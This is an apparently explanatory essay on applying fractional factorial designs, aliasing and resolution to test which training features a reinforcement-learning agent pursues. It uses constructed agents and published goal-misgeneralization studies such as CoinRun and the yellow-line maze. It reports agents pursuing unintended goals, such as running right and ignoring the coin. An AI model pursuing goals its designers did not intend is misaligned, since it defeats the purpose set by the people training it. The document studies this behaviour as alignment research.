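# Aliasing and resolution in fractional tests of what a reinforcement-learning agent pursues

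## Features, test levels and aliased effects

A fractional factorial design is an experiment that tests only a chosen subset of the possible combinations of conditions. Statisticians devised it for field trials and later used it in factories. The same designs can help researchers study reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect a reward. Researchers can use them to find out which of the things that accompanied the reward in training an agent has learned to pursue.

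An agent might train in thousands of small mazes where the reward always comes from reaching a single green disc in the upper right corner. Eventually it reaches the disc nearly every time. It may be heading for green things, for discs, for the upper right corner, or only for something with all of these properties, and its training score would be the same in each case. More training in such mazes wouldn't show which goal it has, because the properties always occur together. To find out, a tester has to build new levels that separate them, for example with a blue disc in the corner or a green square.

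In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen even when the reward is correct, because the intended and unintended goals coincided throughout training. In the platform game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the far end of the level during training, so getting the coin coincided with reaching the end.

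Statisticians call this confounding. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives a small example. A chemist makes four runs, two at 250° with 1.0% catalyst and two at 200° with 1.5%. The difference in average yield between the two pairs could be due to the temperature, the catalyst, or both. The agent's training record is even less informative, because the chemist changed the temperature and catalyst between runs, while the relevant features never changed across the training mazes.

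### Two features in four levels

The later examples all use the same test. The tester puts one object in a level, lets the agent play that level for many episodes, and records the response, which is the share of episodes in which the agent goes to the object. Each feature of the object or the level takes one of two values. Plus means the value from training, and minus means another value that the tester has picked. A stands for colour, B for shape, C for position, D for count and E for a fifth feature when there is one. Count is an exception to the rule of one object, because when D is minus the level holds several identical copies, and reaching any of them counts as going to the object. A test level is one combination of these signs, and the training cell is the combination in which every sign is plus. In the statistical literature, a test level is called a "run", and "level" means a value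 of a factor.

The measured effect of a feature depends on the choice of minus value. An effect of colour, for example, is always the effect of green compared with whatever the tester used instead. Rocke warns that too short a range between the two values gives no measurable effect. A tester who replaces green with a slightly bluer green may conclude that colour is irrelevant when the agent did not register the change.

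Here is one agent's record in the four combinations of colour and shape, with made-up numbers. The examples use constructed agents because no published goal test seems to have used a fractional design over the features of the goal. The arithmetic is small enough to check by hand.

| | Training shape (B +) | Other shape (B −) |
|---|---|---|
| Training colour (A +) | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Other colour (A −) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

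The main effect of a feature is the mean response when the feature is at plus, less the mean response when it is at minus. For colour, that is (0.96 + 0.70)/2 − (0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 0.83 − 0.15 = 0.68. For shape, it is (0.96 + 0.20)/2 − (0.70 + 0.10)/2 = 0.58 − 0.40 = 0.18.

The interaction measures how much the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. Changing the colour back to green raises the response by 0.76 with the training shape and by 0.60 with the other shape. The interaction, written AB, is half the difference between those two effects, or 0.08. Calculating it from the effect of shape, which is 0.26 on green objects and 0.10 on the others, gives the same value.

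The convention of halving, which Daniel also uses in *Fractional Replication in Industrial Research*, lets one recipe cover every effect. Box and Hunter (1961) state the recipe in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*: an effect is the sum of the responses, each with a plus or minus sign, divided by half the number of runs. For a main effect, the sign is the feature's own. For an interaction, it is the product of the signs of the features involved, so AB has a plus where colour and shape have the same sign and a minus where they differ: (0.96 − 0.70 − 0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08. As Pashley and Bind (2021) point out in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, regression coefficients fitted to such data are half as large, because a coefficient measures the change per unit and the step from −1 to +1 is two units.

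This agent mostly follows colour. Shape also matters, and it matters more when the colour is right. An agent wandering around a small maze will reach some objects by chance, so the 0.10 in the last cell does not necessarily mean that this agent weakly pursues blue squares.

The responses can also be calculated from the effects. Pashley and Bind write each cell's response as the overall average plus half the sum of the effects, each with the sign it has in that cell. The average here is 0.49, so the training cell's response is 0.49 + (0.68 + 0.18 + 0.08)/2 = 0.96. The average and the three effects therefore contain the same information as the four responses. With fewer responses than effects, the responses can't determine every effect separately, which causes the problems with fractional tests.

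Apart from any aliasing, an estimated effect is subject to noise. Box and Hunter give its variance as 4σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of a single observation and N is the number of runs. When each observation is a share of n independent episodes, σ² is at most 0.25/n, so the standard error of any effect is at most one over the square root of the total number of episodes. With a hundred episodes in each of the four levels, this upper bound is 0.05, which is too large to estimate an interaction of 0.08 with much precision. With four hundred in each, the bound falls to 0.025.

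### Half the levels, half the answers

Each added feature doubles the number of levels in a full crossing. It also adds effects, most of which are interactions among three or more features.

| Features | Test levels | Main effects | Two-feature interactions | Higher interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 10 | 16 |

The course chapter *Fractional factorial designs* (not Rocke's slides, which have almost the same title) remarks that with five features, half of the experiment goes into effects that involve at least three of them. The share is larger with seven features. Purdue University's *2k−p Fractional Factorial Design* (2006) counts 128 runs and 127 effects, 99 of which involve at least three features. If nobody cares about those 99 effects, estimating them looks like a waste, though how much a tester saves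 by skipping them depends on what a level costs to build.

A fraction is a chosen half, quarter or smaller part of all the combinations. The choice matters because a tester who keeps only the levels with a green object has nothing to compare green with. Testers usually choose the fraction with a generator, a rule that ties the sign of one feature to the product of the signs of others. With three features, colour (A), shape (B) and position (C), the rule might be C = AB. The tester writes out the four combinations of colour and shape, then puts the object in its training position when the signs of A and B agree and in the other position when they differ. This gives four levels instead of eight, with each feature at plus in two levels and at minus in the other two.

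The tester estimates the main effect of position by adding up the responses with the signs of C, and the interaction of colour and shape by adding them up with the signs of AB. The generator makes these two lists of signs identical, so there is only one sum, and it equals the main effect of C plus the interaction AB. If the sum is 0.40, the agent may care about position, or it may be indifferent to position and respond to green more strongly on discs than on squares. A combination of the two effects would also fit. Effects that a fraction can estimate only as a sum or a difference are aliased, and each is an alias of the other. Running more episodes would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate the two effects.

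Nobody has to compare columns of signs to find the aliases. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of pluses, which the literature writes as I and which behaves like the number 1. Any letter squared is therefore I. Multiplying both sides of C = AB by C turns the generator into I = ABC, the defining relation of this fraction: in each of the four chosen levels, the three signs multiply to plus. To find the alias of any effect, multiply it into the defining relation and strike out the squares. For colour:

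A = A × ABC = A²BC = BC

So the estimated main effect of colour contains the interaction of shape and position.

A generator can also carry a minus sign. C = −AB selects the four levels that C = AB leaves out, the defining relation becomes I = −ABC, and the estimates are differences instead of sums. Daniel's worked example uses a minus sign, and his calculation for the first factor yields A − BC. The choice of half hardly matters in a chemical plant, where either setting can be called plus, but it matters in a goal test, because plus has a fixed meaning and only the half with I = ABC contains the training cell.

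To use only a quarter of the levels, the tester needs two generators. The defining relation then contains the product from each generator and the product of those two, because multiplying two columns of pluses gives another column of pluses. Every effect has three aliases, or seven with a third generator. Writing out the whole relation each time is worthwhile because the third product can be shorter than either of the first two, and short products cause the most serious aliasing.

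### Resolution

Full factorial designs, which test every combination of factor levels, came before fractional ones. Fisher (1937) gave factorial design a chapter in *The Design of Experiments*, and his work on it was part of agricultural research at the Rothamsted station in England. Daniel credits Finney (1943), in *The fractional replication of factorial arrangements*, with the step from testing every combination to testing only a fraction of them. (Later authors usually date that paper 1945, but Rothamsted's catalogue lists it as 1943.) According to *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (1946), aliasing makes fractional designs of little use with fewer than five factors, but with five or more, they can be arranged so that main effects and two-factor interactions are aliased only with higher-order interactions.

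That is discouraging for goal tests, where three or four features are a natural number to suspect. The reason is clearer in terms of resolution, which grades a fraction by how badly it mixes effects together. Beder and Diestelkamp (2015), in *Box-Hunter resolution in nonregular fractional factorial designs*, credit the idea to Box and Hunter's 1961 paper, which contains the definition. A design has resolution R if no effect of p factors has an alias with fewer than R − p factors. For example, when R = 4, no main effect (p = 1) has an alias with fewer than three factors. Box and Hunter write R as a Roman numeral and observe that it equals the number of letters in the shortest product in the defining relation, which is a quick way to find it.

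The shortcut applies to regular fractions, which are built from generators. In a regular fraction, any two effects are either completely aliased or not aliased at all. In other designs, effects can be partially aliased, and Beder and Diestelkamp's paper is about extending the original definition to those designs.

Box and Hunter explicitly describe resolutions III, IV and V, and resolution II follows from their general definition. The table lists the lowest-order aliases that occur at each resolution, which are the worst case.

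| Resolution | Shortest product | Main effects have as aliases | Two-feature interactions have as aliases | Simplest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 2 letters | other main effects | the average response | I = AB |
| III | 3 letters | two-feature interactions | main effects | I = ABC |
| IV | 4 letters | three-feature interactions | other two-feature interactions | I = ABCD |
| V | 5 letters | four-feature interactions | three-feature interactions | I = ABCDE |

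The last column explains the 1946 verdict. A half-fraction of three features can reach at most resolution III, because the product that defines it can contain at most three letters. Four features allow resolution IV. A half-fraction needs at least five features to avoid aliasing any main effect or two-feature interaction with another.

Training also fits into this scheme, one resolution below the lowest in the table. A training set in which no feature changes is a fraction with one cell. Its defining relation includes the single letters, I = A = B = C = D, so its resolution is I and every main effect is an alias of the average response. A tester who adds only one test level, with all the features changed at once, moves up to resolution II, which is also where Rocke's chemist was. If the agent ignores the blue square in the far corner, the tester learns that something about the green disc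 mattered, but not what.

An experimenter may accept a lower resolution to get clearer estimates of one factor's effects. *Fractional factorial designs* describes a factory experiment on springs, with five factors in sixteen runs, that used the defining relation I = BCDE although I = ABCDE was available. This lowers the resolution from V to IV, but the main effect of A is then aliased only with the five-factor interaction, and the two-factor interactions that involve A are aliased only with four-factor interactions. The chapter suggests that one might choose this design if A and its interactions seemed likely to be important beforehand. A tester who already suspects that an agent pursues one particular feature out of five is in much the same position.

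### Hierarchy and heredity

An aliased sum estimates one effect only if the experimenter assumes that the other effects in it are zero or close to zero. *Fractional factorial designs* states that the effect cannot be estimated at all without this assumption. Experimenters usually base it on effect hierarchy, the assumption that main effects are larger than interactions and low-order interactions are larger than high-order ones. Purdue University's notes instead define effect hierarchy by probability: lower-order effects are more likely to be important, and effects of the same order are equally likely to be important.

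Rocke justifies the assumption with calculus. A main effect approximates a slope, and an interaction approximates a mixed derivative. Over a small region, a smooth function is nearly a straight line or a plane, so the higher terms shrink. Box and Hunter argue similarly for continuous variables. For qualitative variables, such as a choice between two solvents, they instead argue that people run a factorial experiment because they expect the solvents to behave alike in at least some respects.

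Neither argument applies well to an agent in a maze. Green and blue may lie on a continuum, but disc and square, as the tester uses them, do not, and the tester wants to try values far from those used in training. The response also tends to jump rather than change gradually, because an agent that treats an object as its goal goes to it in most episodes and otherwise mostly leaves it alone. Hierarchy may still hold for a given agent, as it does for the colour-follower above, whose effects were 0.68, 0.18 and 0.08, but assuming it requires a justification other than smoothness.

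A related assumption, effect sparsity, is that only a few of the effects are important. It is easier to believe of agents, since an agent may well have learned to respond to a single feature. It is also useful. Rocke shows that if any one of four factors in the half-fraction with I = ABCD has no influence, alone or in combination, the eight runs amount to a full crossing of the other three.

Effect heredity is a principle for judging which interactions are plausible. In its strict form, an interaction is active only if all its component features have main effects. In the weaker form given in the Purdue notes, at least one of them must have a main effect. The choice between the two forms can change the conclusion, as it does in an example from the notes, though the notes do not use the example to show this.

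The example is an experiment on the filtration rate of a chemical process, with temperature, pressure, concentration and stirring rate as the four factors. All sixteen runs are available, but the analysis in the notes first uses only the eight with I = ABCD. In those eight, the estimated main effects are 19.0 for temperature, 1.5 for pressure, 14.0 for concentration and 16.5 for stirring. One aliased pair, temperature by concentration plus pressure by stirring, has a combined estimate of −18.5, and either interaction could account for it. Strict heredity rules out pressure by stirring because it requires both factors to have large main effects, and the effect of pressure is small. Weak heredity allows both interactions because it requires only one such factor, and stirring has a large effect. Adding the other eight runs separates the two estimates, giving −18.13 for temperature by concentration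 and −0.38 for pressure by stirring.

Strict heredity led to the right answer here, but hierarchy did less well. With all sixteen runs, the main effect of concentration is 9.88, only a little over half the size of its interaction with temperature. The half-fraction estimate was 14.0 because it also included a three-factor interaction of 4.13, of a kind usually assumed to be negligible. A single teaching example is poor evidence of how often either assumption holds, but it does show that hierarchy can fail in an ordinary industrial process.

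Box and Hunter thought it too strong, in most practical situations, to say that an experimenter assumes in advance that certain effects are negligible. In their view, the experimenter tentatively entertains the possibility and tries to check it as the results come in. In goal tests, this check matters most when the tester suspects a conjunctive goal, which the agent pursues only when two or more features are all present. Such a goal is consistent with the heredity principle, but it produces main effects and interactions of equal size, so the hierarchy principle doesn't justify attributing an aliased sum to the main effect.

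## What a conjunctive goal looks like in main effects and interactions

The equal sizes follow from a single multiplication. Treat A and B as numbers, +1 for the training value and −1 for the other value. Then (1 + A)/2 is 1 for a green object and 0 for any other colour, and (1 + B)/2 is 1 for a disc and 0 for any other shape. An agent that goes to the object only if it is a green disc has a response equal to the product of the two:

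(1 + A)/2 × (1 + B)/2 = (1 + A + B + AB)/4

Every term has the coefficient 1/4. An effect is twice its coefficient, so A, B and AB each have an effect of 0.5. The same effects can be calculated from the four responses, which are 1 for the green disc and 0 for the rest. The mean response is 0.5 with green and 0 without it, so the main effect of green is 0.5. Restoring the shape adds 1 to the response when the object is green and 0 when it isn't. The interaction is half the difference between those two increases, or 0.5.

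### Conjunctions of more features

Each further feature multiplies the response by another factor, such as (1 + C)/2 for position. With m features, the product expands into 2^m terms, one for each subset of the features, each with coefficient 1/2^m. The term without letters is the average response. The other 2^m − 1 terms are the main effects and interactions, and each effect has size 2^(1−m), twice its coefficient.

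| Features in the conjunction | Average response | Number of effects | Size of each effect | Main effects' share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 7 | 0.25 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 15 | 0.125 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 31 | 0.063 | 16% |

A conjunctive goal produces nonzero effects only among the features in the conjunction. If the tester crosses four features and the agent's goal requires two of them together, the main effects of those two features and the interaction between them are each 0.5, and the other twelve effects are zero.

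Mathematicians call this the Fourier or Walsh expansion of a Boolean function, which is a function whose inputs take only two values. O'Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, builds it from the same products. Each combination of signs has a product of such factors that equals 1 at that combination and 0 everywhere else, and the conjunction is the product for the all-plus combination. O'Donnell also proves that every function of n signs has exactly one expansion of this kind, so only one set of effects can produce a given set of responses in a full crossing, whereas several sets can produce the same responses in a fraction.

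The last column of the table uses another of O'Donnell's results, that the variance of the response across all combinations is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the average. The coefficients of a conjunction are equal, so the main effects' share of the variance is m out of 2^m − 1. An analyst who kept only the main effects of a three-feature conjunction would predict a response of 0.5 in the training cell, where the true value is 1, and −0.25 in the level with all three features changed.

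The effects also become harder to measure as the conjunction gains features. With 1,600 episodes in total, the standard error is at most 0.025. That bound is 5% of the size of each effect in a two-feature conjunction and 40% in a five-feature one.

When the agent seldom goes to the object, no effect can be large. *Sketching Approximability of (Weak) Monarchy Predicates*, a 2022 computer-science paper, states that for a function with values 0 and 1, no coefficient is larger in size than the average. In the units used here, no effect can be larger in size than twice the average response. Every effect of a perfect conjunction reaches this limit.

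### Hierarchy and heredity

A conjunction violates effect hierarchy because its highest-order interaction is as large as its main effects. If the tester uses the half-fraction with C = AB and the agent pursues green discs wherever they are, the estimated effect of position is 0.5, which comes entirely from the interaction between colour and shape.

Heredity, however, holds in its strict form, because every feature in an active interaction also has a main effect. (Some statisticians call this "hierarchy" too. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) uses "strong hierarchy" for what is here strict heredity.) *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote* (2024) describes using hierarchy and heredity together to break aliases. For a suspected conjunction, only heredity is safe to use. It can settle which of two aliased interactions is active, as it did in the filtration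 experiment, but it gives no reason to reject a main effect aliased with an interaction.

Heredity doesn't always hold, however. An agent might go to the object whenever its colour and shape are both from training or both changed. It would have an interaction of 1 and no main effects, and its training score would be perfect. This goal is strange, and a tester may reasonably think it unlikely, but can't rule it out from the training record.

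A conjunctive goal is compatible with effect sparsity if that means the agent responds to few features, but not if it means few effects are active. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* takes from Lim and Hastie a distinction between the number of non-zero coefficients in a model and the number of raw features it needs. Their example, Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂, has three coefficients but only two features, and it is the two-feature conjunction apart from the constant and the scale. A conjunction of three features has seven effects.

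*A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (2017) separates aliased effects by describing two-level data with conditional main effects. A conditional main effect is the effect of one feature at a fixed value of another. For the green-disc agent, the effect of colour is 1 among discs and 0 among squares, which is easier to read than two effects of 0.5. The two descriptions contain the same information, because the first number is A + AB and the second is A − AB. However, the paper notes that the usual principles of hierarchy and heredity do not apply to conditional main effects.

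### Four goals with the same training score

The next table compares the conjunctive goal with three others. All four agents go to the green disc every time in training, so their behaviour there doesn't distinguish them. The additive agent responds to colour and shape separately, and each contributes half of its response.

| Goal | Green disc | Green square | Blue disc | Blue square | A | B | AB |
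|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour and shape | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Colour or shape | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Additive preference | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last three agents have identical main effects. A tester who estimated only main effects would know that both colour and shape matter, but not whether the agent needs both, accepts either, or is drawn more strongly by two than by one. Only the interaction separates them, and a fractional test may alias it with another effect. The crossing of colour and shape in 298 agents gives some evidence about which of these rows trained agents resemble.

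An agent with an either-or goal stays away only if both features are absent, so its response is 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B)/4, or (3 + A + B − AB)/4. With three features, the effects have size 0.25, as in a conjunction, but their signs alternate, with positive main effects, negative two-feature interactions and a positive three-feature interaction. The three-feature interaction is also positive in a conjunction, so its sign does not distinguish a goal that requires all three features from one that requires at least one.

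Readers who look up the conjunction in O'Donnell's book will find a different sign convention. The first example is a function called max₂, which has a negative interaction term. O'Donnell says it represents logical AND, which is correct when −1 stands for "true". Here +1 means that a feature is present, so the same function is the either-or goal.

O'Donnell's second example, the majority of three signs, corresponds to an agent that goes to the object if at least two of three features are right. Each main effect is 0.5, the two-feature interactions are zero, and the three-feature interaction is −0.5. A tester who looked only at main effects and two-feature interactions, assuming the rest was negligible, would mistake this agent for an additive one.

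None of these goals has a negative main effect. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) gives the general rule that the first-order coefficients of a monotone function are never negative. An agent is monotone if its response never falls when the tester restores a training feature. If a full crossing gives a clearly negative main effect, the agent must prefer the changed value in at least some levels. A negative estimate from a fraction doesn't show this, because the estimate may include a negative interaction.

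Real agents sometimes fail or wander into objects by chance. If a conjunctive agent reaches the green disc in 90% of episodes and any other object in 10%, the effects remain equal but each shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, because the gap between the two rates is 0.8 instead of 1.

### The response scale

All the effects so far are differences between probabilities. An analyst could instead use the logarithm of the response, or its logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) discusses additive and multiplicative scales and the linear, log-linear and logistic models related to them. The choice of scale matters because two features can add on one scale and interact on another. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a drive of 100 km. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes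 if the starting speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

The argument against trusting interactions between probabilities comes from *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978), a paper on memory experiments. In Loftus's view, a response probability matters only for what it reflects about some underlying quantity, such as how much a person remembers. Usually, all that is known about the function connecting the two is that it rises. An interaction is then safe to interpret only if the lines in a plot of the four responses cross or touch, because a change of scale can remove any other interaction. For an agent in a maze, the underlying quantity might be its attraction to the object, the sum of a part for colour and a part for shape.

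Suppose that each training feature multiplies the odds of going to the object by 81. If the odds are 1 to 729 for the blue square, they are 1 to 9 for an object with one training feature and 9 to 1 for the green disc, which has both. The corresponding probabilities are 0.001, 0.10 and 0.90. The effects of the two features add exactly on the logit scale, but on the probability scale the main effects are 0.45 and the interaction is 0.35. This looks much like a conjunction because removing the remaining feature from an object with only one can lower the probability by at most 0.10.

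If the starting odds rise to 1 to 9 and the multiplier stays the same, the responses become 0.999, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10, and the interaction is −0.35. The agent looks as if it had an either-or goal because the ceiling now compresses the gain from the second feature.

Suppose instead that the conjunction is soft, so that the agent reaches the green disc with probability 0.90 and each wrong feature cuts that probability to a third of its value. The responses are then 0.90, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10, which give an interaction of 0.20. Because the probability is a product, its logarithm is a sum, so the interaction disappears on the log scale, though not on the logit scale.

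| Agent | Responses, from green disc to blue square | AB, probability | AB, log | AB, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds in log-odds, near the floor | 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.001 | 0.35 | −1.05 | 0 |
| Adds in log-odds, near the ceiling | 0.999, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | −0.35 | −1.05 | 0 |
| Soft conjunction | 0.90, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Conjunction with wandering | 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

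In the half-fraction with C = AB, the last three columns also give the estimates for position if the agent ignores position. Near the floor, the estimate is 0.35, and the analyst may conclude that the agent is drawn to the corner. Near the ceiling, it is −0.35, which suggests that the agent avoids the corner or, if the agent does prefer the corner, hides part of that preference. Taking logits first gives the correct answer of zero in both cases. For the soft conjunction, the estimate is 0.20 on the probability scale and a spurious 0.85 on the logit scale, and only logs bring it to zero. A change of scale corrects an aliased estimate only if it is the right change, and four levels leave no spare comparison for checking it. If the agent never reached the object in some level, the analyst also has to replace that zero with a small number, because zero has no logarithm.

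The conjunction with wandering keeps its interaction on every scale. Three of its four responses are equal and stay equal under any transformation, so A, B and AB are always the same size. *Buy three but get only two* states the rule that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two experiment is always uninterpretable. For the agent near the floor, the smallest effect is the interaction, but a conjunction has no single smallest effect because all three are equal.

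The tie depends on an exact equality, which is hard to establish from data. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions "borderline nonremovable" and warn against claiming one when it arises because a condition was too hard or too easy, since small differences are difficult to detect there. The agent near the floor differs from the wandering conjunction only in its response to the blue square, 0.001 against 0.10. A hundred episodes would usually be enough to tell them apart. But if both agents reached objects with one wrong feature in only 1% of episodes, their blue-square responses would be about 0.00001 and 0.01, and in a hundred episodes they would reach the blue square about zero times and once, respectively.

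Epidemiologists have long separated statistical interaction from the question of whether two causes are both needed. Pearce and Greenland (2022) cite Miettinen's definition, under which synergism exists if some cases require both risk factors. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* gives a test for such synergism on the probability scale. The test assumes that there is no confounding, which the tester ensures by setting the features, and that neither factor ever works in the opposite direction.

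For an agent, the test concerns four versions of a single episode, with the maze and random seed fixed. If restoring a training feature never turns the agent away, twice the interaction equals the share of episodes in which the agent needs both features minus the share in which either one is enough. The agent near the floor must therefore need both in at least 70% of episodes, even though its log-odds are additive. The probability scale is natural for predicting where an agent will go, and Loftus's objection applies to claims about how the agent combines the features internally. A tester with a simulator can replay the same seed in all four versions and count the episodes directly, whereas an epidemiologist can't observe the same patient with and without each exposure.

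## Two objects and two features: the yellow-line maze test

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow star and a red gem. The agent almost always went to the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. In the 2022 version of the paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent trained on a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), and the researchers concluded that it had generalised by colour rather than by shape.

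With yellow as the training colour (A) and the line as the training shape (B), the yellow gem is + on A and − on B, and the red line is − on A and + on B. The product AB is − for both objects, so the test is the half-fraction with I = −AB, which has resolution II. Since A = −B, the tester can estimate only the effect of colour minus the effect of shape. The agent went to the gem in 89% of cases. If it went to the red line in the other 11%, the estimate is 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78. The standard error of the 89% is about three percentage points, so more episodes would add little.

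Putting the two objects in the same maze loses further information. With separate mazes, the tester could learn from the average of the two responses as well as their difference. That average equals the overall mean response minus half of AB, and it is 0 for a perfect conjunctive goal and 1 for a perfect either-or goal. In a shared maze, if the tester counts only episodes that end at one of the objects, the two shares add up to 1 whatever the agent's goal is, so their average is always 0.5.

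Tests of image classifiers have the same problem. Cue-conflict images combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the texture of an elephant. The usual shape-bias score is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either shape or texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that these images measure which cue dominates when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each.

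### What the choice leaves open

The table shows what agents with different goals would do with each object alone and with both together.

| Goal | Yellow gem alone | Red line alone | Both in one maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Goes to it | Ignores it | Gem |
| Shape only | Ignores it | Goes to it | Line |
| Colour and shape | Ignores it | Ignores it | Neither, or one of them by chance |
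| Colour or shape, equally | Goes to it | Goes to it | No preference |
| Colour or shape, but colour more | Goes to it | Goes to it | Usually the gem |

The 89% rules out a goal based only on shape. It also counts against a strict conjunctive goal, because an agent that wants a yellow line has no reason to prefer either object. But it doesn't show whether the agent ignores red lines or would go straight to one if there were no yellow gem.

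A less strict conjunctive goal also remains possible. Suppose an agent reaches a yellow line in 90% of episodes, a yellow gem on its own in 32%, a red line on its own in 4% and a red gem in 1%. If its choices between the yellow gem and the red line followed the same proportions, it would pick the gem in 32 of every 36 episodes (89%) that ended at an object. This agent usually needs both features, and its interaction of 0.275 is nearly as large as its main effect of shape, 0.305.

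The tester could settle this by putting the yellow gem and the red line in separate mazes and counting the episodes in which the agent reaches nothing. If the agent goes to both objects, either feature alone is enough. If it ignores both, it may pursue only objects with both features, or it may be unable to navigate the maze. Testing it with a yellow line in mazes of the same difficulty would show whether it can still navigate, and testing it with a red gem would show how often it reaches an object that has neither feature.

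The tester can also keep both objects in one maze and record "neither" as a third outcome, as Brown and Young (2026) did in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. The tester would still need to check the agent's abilities. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes such a check for agents that earn little reward in levels where the intended goal and a suspected substitute call for different behaviour. The researchers also scored these agents on the substitute goal, and on levels where the two goals coincide, to see whether they were pursuing something else or just behaving incapably. In a maze with a gem and a red line, a conjunctive agent would score badly on both colour and shape, so only the levels with the yellow line could show that it was still capable.

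### The coin, the end and the wall

CoinRun's training levels have a similar problem, but with places instead of colours and shapes. The coin is always at the right-hand end, where there is also a wall, so going to the coin, the end or the wall amounts to the same thing in training. When Koch and colleagues tested an agent in levels with the coin in a random place, it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end, though it sometimes ran into the coin by accident.

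Again the agent had a choice between a coin away from the end of the level and an end without a coin. Its behaviour rules out the goal of reaching the coin wherever it is. An agent that wanted a coin only at the end of the level might behave the same way, because it would have to go there to look. The researchers found the same pattern in a maze where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

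They also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels. As that share rose, the agents less often missed the coin and ran to the end. The randomized levels break the alias between the coin and the end of the level during training, so an agent that heads for the end regardless loses reward.

Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the end of the level, the wall there, or movement to the right. For the 2022 version, the researchers made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. The true rate of stopping could still be as high as about 2.6% at the 95% confidence level, but "move right" clearly describes this agent better than "move to the wall".

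The agent used an actor-critic method, in which the actor picks the moves and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, before going through it. In 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin, the estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Because the images varied the coin and the stage of the level independently, an opposite effect of position can't be hiding an effect of the coin. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same levels.

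A tester who listed only objects and places would have missed "move right", which is a way of moving. The yellow-line maze also had features that nobody had listed.

### Colour as three channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the maze test with over 1,000 agents and more than 10 million episodes. They simplified the mazes to 5 × 5 squares without dead ends, drew the objects in pure colours and let either object end the episode. This cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes. Most conditions had 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. Each agent then played the same 1,000 new levels.

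The researchers tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object to find out how often it touches an object by accident. It stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of episodes on its way to the line, so they treated 80% as a full preference. On that scale, a preference for colour or shape can normally produce a difference of at most 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The 20% figure can't be used to correct the original 89%, because the original mazes were as large as 25 × 25 and in some of them the agent could reach one object only by going over the other.

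The researchers also recorded how long episodes lasted. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for a random agent. Episode length helps to identify conjunctive goals in mazes so small that "neither" is a rare outcome. An agent that pursued only a yellow line would wander for a long time until it happened to reach one of the two objects, so it would split its episodes about evenly between them. An agent with an either-or goal would also split its episodes about evenly, but it would reach an object in about four steps.

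In the original choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference but still finished quickly, which fits an either-or goal better than a conjunctive one. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents could no longer reach either object quickly. A conjunctive agent would also be slow with a blue line, but it would be slow with red and green lines too, and most agents were not.

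The colour of the line should not matter so much to an agent that has learned to follow either yellow or lines. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference to how the agent receives the image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red, full green and no blue. In the next table, a plus means the object has the same value as the yellow line from training.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel | Shape |
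|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | + | + | + | − |
| Red line | + | − | + | + |
| Green line | − | + | + | + |
| Blue line | − | − | − | + |

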